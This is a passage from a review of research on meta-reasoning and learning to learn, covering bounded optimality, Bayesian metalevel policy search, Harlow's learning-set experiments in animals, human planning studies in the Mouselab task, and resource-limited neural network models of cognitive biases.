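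Lin and colleagues call optimal meta-reasoning "utterly impractical" despite their theorem. They set up the meta-reasoning problem by running the planner to completion and recording each step, but by then the rover already has its plan. If the rover doesn't know in advance how the planner will progress, it has to learn this by trial and error, which is harder still. And since meta-reasoning takes noticeably longer than planning, the rover must also decide how to divide its time between the two.

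They therefore built an approximation. Their planner keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action, and the limits fall as it computes. The agent assumes that the next round of planning will lower each limit by no more than the last round did. It runs another round if the predicted change in its plan is worth the delay, without considering any rounds after that.

Lin and colleagues define the **metareasoning gap** to measure how much an agent could gain by thinking well. The gap is the expected cost of following the agent's initial rule of thumb, divided by the expected cost under optimal meta-reasoning. A gap of 1 means thinking can't help. Nobody can compute the optimal policy in realistic cases, so Lin and colleagues divide instead by the cost of the best plan, ignoring the cost of thinking, which gives an upper bound on the gap.

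The test problems used a grid of 100 by 100 cells with winds that push the agent. In the simplest version, where the bound on the gap was between 10 and 12, the approximation beat every simpler rule, including those that made the agent think for a fixed time or at random. It also did well when the penalty for thinking was about ten times higher in the starting cell than elsewhere, because the agent moved off before planning further. It did badly when the wind carried the agent away from the goal as it thought. The agent would drift into a cell it had never considered, have to think again because it had no record of progress there, and drift further. The best policy was to plan for one to three rounds and then move. Adding a wind that gave lost agents a way back improved the results, although it reduced the bound at the starting cell from 3.8 to 1.8. The gap at the start is therefore an imperfect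 guide to how much thinking can help later.

Looking several rounds ahead made performance worse in these experiments, although in principle it should have corrected the myopic assumption. This happened because each prediction about the planner relied on earlier predictions, so errors accumulated.

### Deciding how to decide

The rover's extra decision starts an infinite regress. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They could pick an amount immediately or first choose a method for picking it. They could also think about which method to choose, or about how to think about that, with no obvious place to stop.

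The regress is a problem for any theory in which a limited agent decides in the best way, because finding the best way is itself a decision. The economist Barton Lipman argued in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) that such a theory can be consistent. He continued the regress beyond every finite level and showed that it generates a model of all the options as the agent perceives them, including every way of refining those perceptions. Within that model, the agent must choose what it perceives as best, so it has no further decision to make about how to decide.

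Thorstad objects that such a model has little to do with the problems limited agents face. The effort needed at each higher level rises quickly, while the benefit soon shrinks. Thorstad also cites Philippe Mongin's result that a solution exists only if the agent's procedure picks the same action whatever the evidence. Thorstad proposes treating each level as a separate problem with its own standard. People can act on only the first few levels, and the right amount of twelfth-order deliberation may be none. This explains why an agent may stop, but not how to choose well at the levels where it does deliberate.

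### Choosing a program instead of a thought

Stuart Russell helped develop the theory of optimal meta-reasoning but later moved away from it as a definition of rationality, because he and Subramanian found that Good's type II rationality leaves out the time needed to choose the computations. Ignoring time altogether is no better, since a chess program that always finds the right move might take $10^{50}$ times too long.

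Bounded optimality asks only for the best program that the machine can run. If $L_M$ is the set of programs that fit on machine $M$, and $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ is the average utility of running program $l$ in a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$, the bounded-optimal program is

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in L_M} V(l,M,\mathbf{E}).$$

Time the program spends thinking, or thinking about thinking, affects its utility, so the definition already accounts for it. A best program always exists because a finite machine can hold only finitely many programs. On a computer with eight megabytes of memory, at least one program must have the best expected results in tournament chess. But the number of candidates has about 20 million digits, and the definition doesn't help find the best one.

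Russell gave up the idea that each decision, or each stretch of thinking, has to be optimal by itself. He also made the standard relative to a machine and the environments it will meet. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) even says that "the notion of rational action does not make sense for bounded systems". Thorstad disagrees. Suppose a traveller books the first hotel room that costs under $150, is within five miles and meets a few other conditions. They might reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and end up with a barely acceptable one. Thorstad would call this an irrational choice produced by a rational procedure. Russell would ask only whether another procedure would have done better on average. Russell's question is more useful for building machines, because a designer can change the procedure but can't step in at every choice.

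Russell and Subramanian found bounded-optimal programs for a simple machine that sorts letters by postcode. The machine has several neural networks, of which the slower ones read addresses more accurately. If the next letter always arrives after a fixed time, the best program runs the most accurate network that finishes in time. If letters arrive at random, it is better to run a fast network first, then slower ones, and use the best answer available when the next letter arrives. In a simulation with six letters a minute, the best sequence was about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sorter doesn't choose between networks as it runs, because an algorithm has already worked out the sequence.

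The sorter therefore faces no regress. But its designer had to choose the sequence, and for a harder problem would also have to decide how long to search for a good program. Bounded optimality thus moves the regress to the designer. This is still an improvement when the agent will make many decisions, because the designer can work without a deadline and the same work serves every decision. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the two standards coincide for an agent that will make one decision in one situation, and designing the program is then as hard as choosing the computations.

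A designer can also let the machine learn part of the program. Russell and Subramanian proved that if each learned network is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and its estimated accuracy is within $\epsilon_q$ of its true accuracy, the resulting sequence falls short of the optimum by at most $\epsilon+2\epsilon_q$. Both conditions hold only with high probability, so the bound does too. If both errors are one percentage point, the sorter falls short of the optimum by at most three percentage points.

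### Fitting the value of a computation by trial

People seem to have solved this problem somehow. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it evaluated 200 million positions per second, while Kasparov evaluated about three. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) suggest that people learn from experience which thoughts are worth having. They built a method that does the same for machines, called **Bayesian metalevel policy search** (BMPS).

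The method relies on lower and upper limits on the true benefit of a computation, which are much easier to calculate than the benefit itself. The lower limit is the myopic value of information, $L$, which is the gain if the agent stops after this computation. The upper limit is the value of perfect information, $P$. At the start of the simulation example, $L$ is 0.083, $P$ is 0.125, and the true benefit of the best sequence of simulations is 0.105. After one success, $L$ is zero, $P$ is 0.042, and the true benefit is 0.021.

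The upper limit can be far too high when there are many unknowns, because a sensible agent will investigate only a few of them. Callaway and colleagues therefore add a third quantity, $P_{\text{sub}}$, which is the value of perfect information about only the unknowns relevant to this computation. The estimated net value is a weighted mixture,

$$\hat V = w_1L+w_2P+w_3P_{\text{sub}}-w_4c,$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The weight on the cost $c$ is at least 1, and can be larger because one computation often leads to others that the agent must also pay for. The agent performs the computation with the highest estimate and stops when none is above zero.

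Training finds the weights in four steps:

1. Choose a set of weights.
2. Let the agent use them on a large number of simulated problems.
3. Record its average reward after subtracting the cost of its computations.
4. Use all the results so far to choose more promising weights, and repeat.

For the last step, BMPS uses Bayesian optimisation, a search method that predicts the results of untried settings from those already tried. It suits slow experiments with few settings to adjust. Here there are only three, because the first three weights must add up to 1.

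The simulation example also shows that a mixture can't always match the optimal policy. The agent should simulate again after one success and stop after three successes and two failures. But $L$ is zero in both states, and $P$ is slightly higher in the state where the agent should stop (0.0424 against 0.0417), so no weights give the right decision in both. The best mixture runs one simulation too many after three successes and two failures. Its average net gain is 0.0764, compared with 0.0768 for the optimal policy and 0.0733 for the myopic rule.

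### Three tests

Callaway and colleagues first tested BMPS on deciding when to stop collecting evidence. The agent could collect up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting one of two outcomes, such as whether a share price would rise or fall. It gained 1 if it was right and lost 1 if it was wrong. The problem was small enough to solve exactly, and BMPS came within 5.2 percent of the optimum at every penalty tested for collecting evidence. It beat the myopic rule by 7 to 36 percent wherever more than one piece of evidence was worth collecting.

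They also fitted the mixture directly to the exact values. When the penalty for gathering evidence was small, perfect information had the largest weight of the benefit terms. At a penalty of 0.1, its weight fell to zero and the formula became the myopic rule, which makes sense because an agent that can justify only one computation has no reason to consider later ones.

In the second test, the agent chose among two to five options with unknown success rates and could simulate any of them. The third test was a planning problem on a branching map, where each location held a reward of 1 or −1. The agent could uncover rewards before choosing a path, for a penalty each. The largest maps had 127 locations, too many for an exact solution. The table gives average rewards minus the penalties for computation, and the planning figures are per move.

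| Method | Choosing an option | Planning a path |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 | Not available for all maps |
| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Standard deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 | Not tested |
| Computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

On the two smallest map sizes, where an exact solution was possible, BMPS earned 98.4 percent of the optimum. The blinkered policy was slightly better at choosing an option, but Callaway and colleagues had to devise a new version of it for planning, because learning about one location affects the value of every path through that location.

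The deep-learning result shows why the limits on the value of a computation matter. The network had to learn from practice alone what makes a computation worthwhile, and after more than 200,000 practice problems it did worse than the myopic rule. BMPS used fewer than a fifth as many problems.

### Counting the time spent on meta-reasoning

These tests penalized the agent for its computations but not for choosing them. Callaway and colleagues included that overhead in a hypothetical emergency in which a tornado is approaching and an official has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit. A supercomputer can simulate the storm's effect on one city at a time, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours.

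The myopic rule does not help here. Each city has a 10 percent chance of severe damage, so without further information the official should evacuate them all. One reassuring simulation lowers a city's chance to 5 percent, at which the expected loss from not evacuating equals the cost of evacuating. A single simulation therefore has no value unless the official might run another.

If choosing a simulation takes time $t_{\text{MR}}$ and running it takes $t_{\text{sim}}$, the number that fit into $T$ hours is

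$$n=\left\lfloor\frac{T}{t_{\text{MR}}+t_{\text{sim}}}\right\rfloor.$$

BMPS took one to three thousandths of a second per choice. To be cautious, Callaway and colleagues deducted 3.6 seconds from its simulation time, which meant it could run at most one fewer simulation. For every length of simulation, it led to better evacuation decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. The advantage was larger with 30 cities than with 10.

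They then made the simulations unrealistically short, so that choosing them took up a significant share of the time. BMPS often remained ahead even when it could run only half as many simulations as the equal division. It fell behind when choosing a simulation took much longer than running one.

This is good evidence that the overhead can be worthwhile, but equal division is a weak baseline because it doesn't use earlier results. The trial problems also came from the same probability model as the training problems, and real storms might not follow that model. BMPS assumes an exact model of what each computation can reveal, and the time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

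### When training costs more than it saves

The 24 hours did not include training, because Callaway and colleagues fitted the weights beforehand. They recommend the method for problems that an agent will face repeatedly and whose computations are resource-intensive.

In the simulation example, the best mixture gains only about 0.003 more per decision than the myopic rule. Suppose training used 10,000 practice decisions with three real simulations each, and the usual 0.01 was deducted for each simulation. The deductions would total 300, and the agent would have to make nearly 100,000 decisions to recover them. Training takes far less computation if the agent can practise on a probability model, as in the tornado problem, where random draws replaced hours of weather simulation. But somebody must supply an accurate model.

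A new environment may need new training. In the share-price test, changing only the cost of evidence changed which quantities should carry weight. Smaller differences may not matter, since weights fitted to 20 cities also worked for 10 and 30. But an agent that often moves between very different environments could use more computation learning how to think in each one than it saves there, unless what it learns in one carries over to the next.

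## What experiments show about people and animals

Learning that carries over from one problem to the next is easiest to observe in animals, because experimenters can control which problems of a given kind the animals have encountered.

### Harlow's monkeys

In Harry Harlow's 1949 experiment, a rhesus monkey saw two objects and got food if it picked the right one. The same object was correct throughout a problem, whether it was on the left or the right. After a few trials, the monkey got a new problem with two different objects. It could only guess on the first trial, but the result was enough to identify the right object, so its second choice shows how much it learned from one trial.

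*Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews results from monkeys given 344 discrimination problems. Over the first eight problems, the monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. Over the last 112, they did so more than 90 percent of the time. They had improved gradually within the early problems, but by the end nearly all their learning took place between the first trial and the second.

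Harlow called this forming a learning set. It counts as learning to learn because no earlier problem could tell a monkey which of the new objects would lead to food. Medin also rules out two other explanations. The monkeys couldn't have learned one answer for all the problems, because a feature that went with food in one might not in the next. They also weren't just getting used to the apparatus, because such experiments normally begin with plenty of practice at moving objects to get food. *Structure learning in action* separates learning the structure of the task (one object leads to food and the other doesn't) from finding out which object it is this time. In machine-learning terms, the outer loop learns the structure and the inner loop finds the object.

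What the monkeys had been missing at the start is less obvious. Suppose a learner treats each object like the unknown option in the simulation example, with every success rate equally likely. If its first choice is rewarded, it estimates that object's success rate at 2/3 and the other's at 1/2, so it stays. If its first choice fails, it lowers its estimate for that object to 1/3, so it switches. This rule, known as "win-stay, lose-shift", gives the right answer on the second trial of every problem, including the first.

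But that learner already knows that objects matter. A monkey that finds food under a cup on the left might conclude that the food is always on the left. A learner that considers objects and sides equally likely to predict the food will choose correctly when the objects stay in place and guess when they swap, so it should be right about 75 percent of the time if they swap on half the trials. Harlow's monkeys started well below that because they had other habits. They returned to objects they liked even when these were never rewarded, sometimes favoured one side, and sometimes left a rewarded object to try the other one. Much of their learning to learn may have been losing these habits. Nobody could tell them that objects mattered, so they had to solve a small part of the problem that Prat and Lamm think meta-learning research leaves out.

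Even experienced monkeys did not use the evidence perfectly. A success and a failure on the first trial are equally informative, but the monkeys did better after a success early in training and usually did better after a failure once they were well trained.

Harlow thought that the monkeys had replaced particular memories with "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem", and he doubted that they could do much better than chance on an old problem. In later experiments that Medin reviews, monkeys did do much better than chance. Four monkeys trained extensively on 72 pairs of objects still chose correctly about 90 percent of the time between one and seven months later. Medin argues that a learning set need not involve abstract thought. Monkeys might come to expect food in certain circumstances, and this expectation could spread from the objects in old problems to those in new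 ones. Both this account and Harlow's can explain the rise in correct second choices.

Varied training helped monkeys learn new problems. In an experiment by Arthur Riopelle and a colleague, monkeys given ten new problems a day went on to learn new ones better than monkeys given three new problems and seven repeated ones. But the training didn't need many objects. Monkeys trained on 216 problems made from just four objects did very well as soon as they moved on to new objects. Those problems often reversed which of two objects was rewarded, so a monkey couldn't do well by remembering which one had been rewarded before.

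### Other species

*Learning to Learn*, an encyclopedia entry by Thomas (2019), points out that in 1942, before Harlow's work on learning to learn, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson described almost the same idea and drew imaginary learning curves that closely resembled Harlow's real ones. Harlow contributed a way to measure learning to learn, which psychologists soon used to rank species. A child made the right second choice every time after 100 problems, a rhesus monkey did so 85 percent of the time after 400, and a rat and a squirrel did so only 60 percent of the time after 1,800.

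The ranking failed because the problems were visual and primates see unusually well. John Warren, who had proposed it, conceded in 1974 that the other animals might have failed to see the differences between the objects. When Thomas and a colleague gave three rats scented ping-pong balls and rewarded them for picking the odd one out of three, the rats did much better. Between the 16th and 30th problems, they got 87 percent of their second choices right, where guessing would give 33 percent. They had learned to use the result of one try, but not the general rule that choosing the odd ball earns a reward, since they were still guessing on first trials.

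Wolves and dogs also learn to learn. Rivas-Blanco, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *Going back to “basics”*, gave hand-raised animals of both species a version of Harlow's task, usually in one session of ten trials a week. The 15 dogs and 16 wolves that reached the 15th pair of objects needed fewer sessions to learn later pairs, with no detectable difference between the species. By the 15th pair, their accuracy rose from chance to about 75 percent within the first session. They did not come close to the monkeys' near-perfect second choices, but they had far less practice. At the same stage, Harlow's monkeys were only slightly better, reaching a little over 80 percent by the sixth trial of problems 9 to 16.

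These experiments provide evidence for meta-learning but don't test meta-reasoning. The animals learned about the world, but none of them had to decide whether thinking longer was worth the delay.

### Choosing a method by how long it will take

People often know several ways to solve a problem and have to pick one. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, propose that people learn to predict how well each method will work on the problem in front of them and how long it will take. The value of using strategy $s$ on problem $i$ is

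$$\text{VOC}(s,i)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid s,i]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[T\mid s,i],$$

where $U$ is the utility of the result, $T$ is the time the strategy takes, and $\gamma$ is what a unit of time is worth. The learner estimates $\gamma$ from how much it has been earning per second.

Working out either expectation exactly could take longer than solving the problem. In the model, the learner therefore predicts both from easily seen features, such as the length of a list. Each prediction is based on a weighted sum of the features, and the learner updates a strategy's weights by Bayes' rule each time it uses that strategy. To choose a strategy, it draws one set of weights for each from its current beliefs and picks the one predicted to do best. The draws vary widely for a strategy it has rarely tried, so it sometimes picks that strategy and learns more about it.

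Two earlier, simpler theories, SSL and RELACS, assume that people learn which strategy works best on average. A third, SCADS, assumes that people associate strategies with types of problem, but someone has to define the types beforehand.

Lieder and Griffiths tested these theories on sorting numbers into ascending order. Cocktail sort goes back and forth through a list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Merge sort builds short sorted lists and combines them into longer ones. The researchers timed 200 people as they used one of the two methods. Those timings suggest that cocktail sort would take about a minute on a list of 64 numbers with one out of place, but about 17 minutes if the list were in reverse order. Merge sort would take roughly seven minutes either way.

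Another 100 people practised both methods on 11 lists of up to 32 numbers. They then saw 18 new lists and said which method they would use for each. They knew they would have to sort one of these lists by the method they had chosen for it.

| New list | Faster method | How often people chose merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| 49 to 64 numbers, nearly reversed | Merge sort | 82% |
| 49 to 64 numbers, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 30% |
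| Shorter, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 27% |

83 percent of participants chose merge sort more often where it was faster than where it was slower. The new model did so in 70.5 percent of simulations. SSL and RELACS failed because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so a learner that relies on average performance would choose it for the long reversed lists too. The best version of SCADS reached 59 percent, but only after the researchers gave it categories tailored to this experiment.

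This experiment is unusually good at separating learning about the world from learning about one's own methods. The whole list was visible and both methods always produced the right answer, so people only had to predict how long each would take. One limitation is that they carried out the methods on a screen, not in their heads. They may also have done better than the model because they understood the methods. Someone who notices that cocktail sort moves numbers one place at a time can tell, without timing it, that it will be slow on a long reversed list.

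To test the model on methods that people do use in their heads, Lieder and Griffiths simulated John Payne's experiments on choosing between gambles. After practising on ten examples of each of 144 types of decision, the model switched towards quick rules of thumb under time pressure, as people had. SCADS settled on a single strategy and hardly reacted to the time pressure. However, Payne's participants got no feedback, so any learning must have happened before the experiments.

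### Making planning visible

Research on how whole strategies are chosen leaves out the smaller decisions inside them, such as which move to think about next. These decisions are hard to study because nobody can see them, and many different sequences of thoughts can lead to the same action.

The **Mouselab** planning task gets around this by using mouse clicks to stand in for steps of thought. A participant guides a cartoon spider through a web of branching paths, where each location adds or subtracts points. Each location's value is hidden until the participant clicks on it. Each click carries a fee or a delay, and the participant can stop clicking and move at any time.

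This makes the task a metalevel decision process that researchers can watch. The revealed values are the belief state, the clicks are the computations, and moving the spider is the decision to stop. If the web is small enough, a computer can work out the best clicking policy, and researchers can compare people's choices with it.

In one version, 95 people planned 25 routes each. Every location was worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points, with equal probability, and they had to wait three seconds after each click. On average, participants earned 0.92 points less per route than the best policy with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than random clicking. They usually clicked further along whichever path looked best so far, which is close to optimal when all locations are equally uncertain.

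People also planned differently when the structure of the web changed. Another 298 people faced webs in which the extreme values lay at the start of each path, at the end, or anywhere. People compared the beginnings of the paths when the extremes came first, and clicked through small early losses to see the end when the extremes came last. The optimal policy predicted these shifts, while no single fixed rule did. The myopic rule generally predicted people's clicks poorly and earned less.

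Participants consistently departed from the optimal policy in some ways. When they could click anywhere, they preferred to start near the spider and work outwards, even when a location further along was just as informative. In a web where every location was equally uncertain, 92 percent of their clicks followed this order, compared with 76 percent for the optimal policy. The habit had almost no effect on their performance here, and it makes sense in ordinary life, where people often can't tell what their later options will be until they have thought through the earlier ones.

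Participants in these experiments learned the possible values from the instructions, saw examples and passed a quiz before they started. They had little left to learn about the environment, so differences in their clicking mostly reflect how they chose to plan. The experiments measured how well people plan but didn't examine how they came to plan that way. The values revealed by clicking also stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them. Real planning may therefore be further from the optimum.

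### How planning changes with practice

Psychologists call one explanation for good planning **metacognitive reinforcement learning**, meaning that people learn by trial and error which thoughts are worth having. Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies*, provide tools for following such changes from click to click. Models of this kind describe a planning strategy by the weights it puts on several dozen features of a possible click, such as how uncertain the location's value is and whether it lies on a promising path. The value of computation $c$ in belief state $b$ is then roughly

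$$Q(b,c)\approx\sum_j w_j f_j(b,c),$$

where $f_j$ are the features and $w_j$ their weights. The learner usually picks an option with a high value but sometimes tries others. Unlike in Bayesian metalevel policy search, the weights change while the person practises.

Researchers disagree about how people's strategies change. One model, the learned value of computation, assumes that people learn to predict how much each click will be worth and choose accordingly. Another, REINFORCE, adjusts the strategy's weights directly, without learning to predict what clicks are worth. It moves the weights in whatever direction seems to raise the score, so clicks become more common if they tend to go with good results.

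*How do people learn how to plan?* (Jain, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) compared these two models with strategy selection and with no learning. Its 39 participants solved 31 Mouselab problems in which the best approach was to look at the ends of the paths first. The learned value of computation model matched the average learning curve well but kept planning long after people would have stopped. It found the best strategy in 12 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for people. The researchers then added versions with a separate stopping rule or an extra penalty for each click. Between them, the four versions best explained the scores of 20 participants. Strategy selection was best for about 12 and REINFORCE for two.

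This is weak evidence about learning, because 25 participants did well from the beginning and nine never improved much. Only five started badly and got much better, and the original version of the learned value of computation best explained the scores of three of them. The comparison also included four versions of one model but only one version of each alternative, which gave that model more chances to fit best.

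A much larger comparison reversed the result. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (He and Lieder, 2023) fitted 86 models to data from 382 people in two earlier experiments. In one, the best strategy depended on the web: looking far ahead, looking nearby, or following the most promising path. In the other, the conditions differed in how much planning cost and how much people could gain from it. The table shows the estimated percentage of people whose clicks each type of model explained best.

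| Type of model | All 382 people | The 224 who changed how they planned |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 41% | 47% |
| No learning | 34% | 25% |
| Learned value of computation | 20% | 21% |
| Mental habit | 6% | 7% |

The mental-habit model assumes that people repeat the kinds of click they have made before, whether or not those clicks helped. Adding separate stopping rules had improved the fit in the smaller experiment, but now did so for only about 15 percent of learners. The new comparison left out strategy selection, the other strong contender from 2019.

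REINFORCE reproduced several changes in people's behaviour. Its simulated learners planned more over time where planning was worthwhile and less where it wasn't. Where it wasn't, real participants cut back further than the simulated learners and planned less than the best policy would. He and Lieder take this as a sign that planning has a drawback for people beyond the fee for each click. If so, stopping early may be sensible by the participants' own standards.

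The REINFORCE model could fit well even if people were learning about the web as well as about their own thinking. Someone who starts clicking on the ends of paths may have learned that such clicks are useful, or may have noticed that the large values are there and worked out that it makes sense to click there. The model represents both as a change in its strategy weights. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to teach participants everything about the web first and then check whether their planning still improved.

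### Discovering a new way to plan

People might also improve by recalling strategies they already had, so He and Lieder (2024), in *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, designed a web whose best strategy nobody was likely to know. Only one of its three branches starts with a gain. At the end of that branch, one location is worth 50 points and another −50. Each click deducts 1 point at the start of a branch, 3 in the middle and 30 at the end.

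The best strategy is to check the starts of the branches until it is clear which one is good, then spend 30 points to look at one of its two ends. If that end is worth 50, the spider should go there, and if it is worth −50, the other end must be worth 50. This click turns an even bet between 50 and −50, worth nothing on average, into a sure 50, so looking at the other end too would waste 30 points. Finding the good branch takes one click a third of the time and two clicks otherwise. Including the click on an end, the strategy takes 2.67 clicks on average and uses about 32 points.

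Of the 349 participants, 0.8 percent used this strategy on their first trial and 28.6 percent on their 120th. So people can, through experience, discover a new way to plan, but most of these participants hadn't done so after 120 trials.

Among the learning models, REINFORCE best explained the behavior of 61 percent of participants, mental habit 39 percent, and strategy selection less than 1 percent. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the 79 strategies available to the strategy selection model included a close approximation of the best strategy but not the best strategy itself. The mental-habit result is more surprising, because people who repeat earlier clicks regardless of the outcome aren't learning from reward.

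This experiment mixes the two kinds of learning more than the others. The instructions gave the highest and lowest possible values but not the fees, and participants had to discover the pattern of gains and losses. Someone who never used the best strategy may have failed to think of it, or may not have realised that the two ends of the good branch were always opposites.

When He and Lieder fitted REINFORCE to individual participants and simulated it, it discovered the strategy more slowly than they had. The same researchers tried to close this gap in 2025. He and Lieder (2025), in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, reanalysed the data with three additions to the model:

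- An internal reward for a useful click. A click earns this if it leads to a better plan, even before the spider moves. Its size is Russell and Wefald's benefit of a computation, with the old and new plans both judged by what the person now knows.
- A personal value of effort, which makes each click more or less unpleasant for different people.
- Working out the value of stopping. The learner calculates what its current plan is worth instead of learning from experience when to stop.

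For about 70 percent of participants, a model with at least one addition fit better than the plain version. The table compares, for each addition, the people whose best model included it with everyone else.

| Addition to the model | Share of people | Clicks per trial, with and without it | Average score, with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reward | 30% | 1.87 and 1.25 | −3.0 and −4.7 |
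| Personal value of effort | 35% | 1.87 and 1.22 | −3.0 and −4.8 |
| Working out the value of stopping | 9% | 0.43 and 1.70 | −7.8 and −2.5 |

The last row fits the theory poorly, because calculating the value of stopping is closest to what a textbook meta-reasoner would do. But a meta-reasoner also needs to know the value of continuing. Someone who knows exactly what their present plan is worth, but hasn't yet learned how much a 30-point click can improve it, will stop too soon. These are also only differences between groups of people, so participants who clicked more for some other reason, such as more interest in the task, could have produced the same pattern.

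Even with the additions, all the versions discovered the best strategy more slowly than people did, including when He and Lieder compared each version only with the participants it fitted best. One possible reason is that the instructions included the score that the best strategy could achieve. A person who kept scoring below it knew that a better way to plan existed and could try to work it out, while the models could only adjust the weights on their existing features after each result.

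## Meta-learned models with limited resources

Researchers chose the features and update rule for the models of learning to plan. Psychologists can also let training produce the whole learning procedure, as it did for the network that predicted insect lengths. By Aitchison's theorem, the best possible network of this kind predicts exactly as a Bayesian would, but people often don't. Binz and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the network's resources during training. The outer loop then searches for the best learner within this limit, and psychologists can check whether it makes the same mistakes as people.

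### Two kinds of complexity

Binz and colleagues borrow a distinction from the information theorist Thomas Cover. **Algorithmic complexity** is the number of bits needed to implement an algorithm, and **computational complexity** is the space, time or effort needed to run it. An algorithm can be high in one and low in the other. For the simulation problem with 25 unknown options, a table of correct decisions would have nearly two quintillion entries, but looking up a decision would be quick. A program that calculated each decision by working backwards would fit on a page but take impossibly long to run.

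Most resource-rational models limit only the effort of running an algorithm. Some assume that people draw only a few samples, for example, and meta-reasoning models subtract a penalty for each computation. Limiting the size of the algorithm is harder. The traditional measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data, and no general method can calculate it.

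A neural network makes both kinds of limit practical. Its weights store the learning procedure, so limiting the bits in the weights limits algorithmic complexity. Its activity holds the information it is working with, so using fewer units reduces the memory it needs to run, which limits computational complexity. The two limits overlap because removing units also removes the weights on their connections. For example, reducing a fully connected recurrent network from 100 units to 10 reduces its connections from 10,000 to 100.

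The number of bits in a weight depends on how precisely training has to set it. In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz give the weights a probability distribution instead of fixed values. They measure the network's **description length** as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this distribution from a prior. For example, the prior for one weight might be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the network performs well with any typical value from the prior, the weight takes no bits. If it needs a value of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight takes about 3.3 bits, and with a standard deviation of 0.01 it takes about 6.6. Under a tight limit on description length, training can set only the few most important weights precisely.

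### Neglecting base rates and neglecting evidence

In the chess example, one instant reply raised from 20 to 43 percent the chance that the opponent had prepared. Someone who ignored the starting figure would say 75 percent, because prepared opponents reply instantly three times as often as unprepared ones. Someone who ignored the reply would stay at 20 percent. Psychologists have found that people can underreact to the starting figure, which is called **base-rate neglect**, or to the evidence, which is called **conservatism**.

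In *A theory of learning to infer*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) set out to explain when people make each error. They trained a network on a range of probability problems and controlled the number of hidden units, the units between input and output. With only one hidden unit, the network reproduced both biases.

A simplified calculation shows how one unit can make opposite errors. Suppose the unit receives two numbers: how far the base rate is above or below one half, and how far the accuracy of the evidence is above one half (with a minus sign if the evidence is unfavourable). It multiplies each by a weight, adds the results to get $x$, and outputs the probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the base rate in training is always 40 or 60 percent and the evidence is always 90 percent accurate, weights of 4.05 and 5.49 give the Bayesian answer every time. If the base rate is then 10 percent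 and the evidence is favourable but only 60 percent accurate, the correct answer is 14 percent, but the unit outputs 25 percent because it gives the low base rate too little influence.

If the training problems instead had base rates of 10 or 90 percent and evidence that was 60 percent accurate, the two weights would swap. Given a base rate of 40 percent and favourable evidence that is 90 percent accurate, this unit would underreact to the evidence, answering 75 percent when the correct answer is 86 percent. Both errors occur because the correct influence of a probability grows faster as the probability approaches 0 or 1, while a single unit can only fit a straight line to the part of this curve covered by the training problems. A network with more units could fit the curve itself.

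This account predicts that people's biases depend on the problems they are used to. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this in a new experiment and controlled both forms of underreaction by changing the mix of problems. According to *The molecular memory code and synaptic plasticity* (2022), people who repeatedly saw problems with strong evidence and uninformative base rates learned to ignore base rates, and then made errors when base rates were informative.

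The same paper extends the explanation to belief bias, the tendency to reason less accurately about probabilities that are hard to believe. For example, a problem might state that half of all people have had pneumonia. A learner with limited capacity has to concentrate that capacity on the probabilities it encounters often, and it would rarely encounter one like this.

The experiment is better evidence for the theory than the network's match to known biases, because it changed the supposed cause and the biases changed too. But it mainly supports the claim that people adapt to the problems they meet, and is weaker evidence that limited capacity causes the biases. People with plenty of capacity might make similar errors if they assumed the new problems were like the old ones and partly discounted the stated figures.

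### When one reason is enough

A limit on the bits in a model's weights can explain shortcuts in people's choices. Suppose someone has to guess which of two towns is larger, knowing only whether each has an airport, a university and a professional football club. A full calculation would weight each of these clues by how strongly it indicates size and add up the results. In **one-reason decision-making**, the person relies only on the most informative clue that distinguishes the towns. In **equal weighting**, the person counts how many clues favour each town.

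Binz, Samuel Gershman and two coworkers trained a network on many decisions between two options in 2022, with a limit on its description length. As Binz and colleagues describe, its strategy depended on what it knew beforehand:

| What the network knew | How it decided |
|---|---|
| Which clues matter most | By one reason |
| Whether each clue counts for or against | By equal weighting |
| Neither | By a weighted combination |

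In follow-up experiments, people also used one reason when they knew the ranking, and equal weights when they knew the directions. Earlier findings about these shortcuts had looked contradictory, and the model predicts when people should use each.

The shortcuts work well because they usually give the same answer as the full calculation. Suppose all three clues distinguish the towns, and their true weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The answer from the clue with the largest weight then matches the full calculation 91 percent of the time, because the two differ only if both other clues point the other way and together outweigh it. Someone who knows the ranking still has to learn which way the top clue points, but not the directions of the other two. Someone who knows only the directions has no reason to favour any clue, but counting the clues for each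 town still gives the same answer as the full calculation 84 percent of the time.

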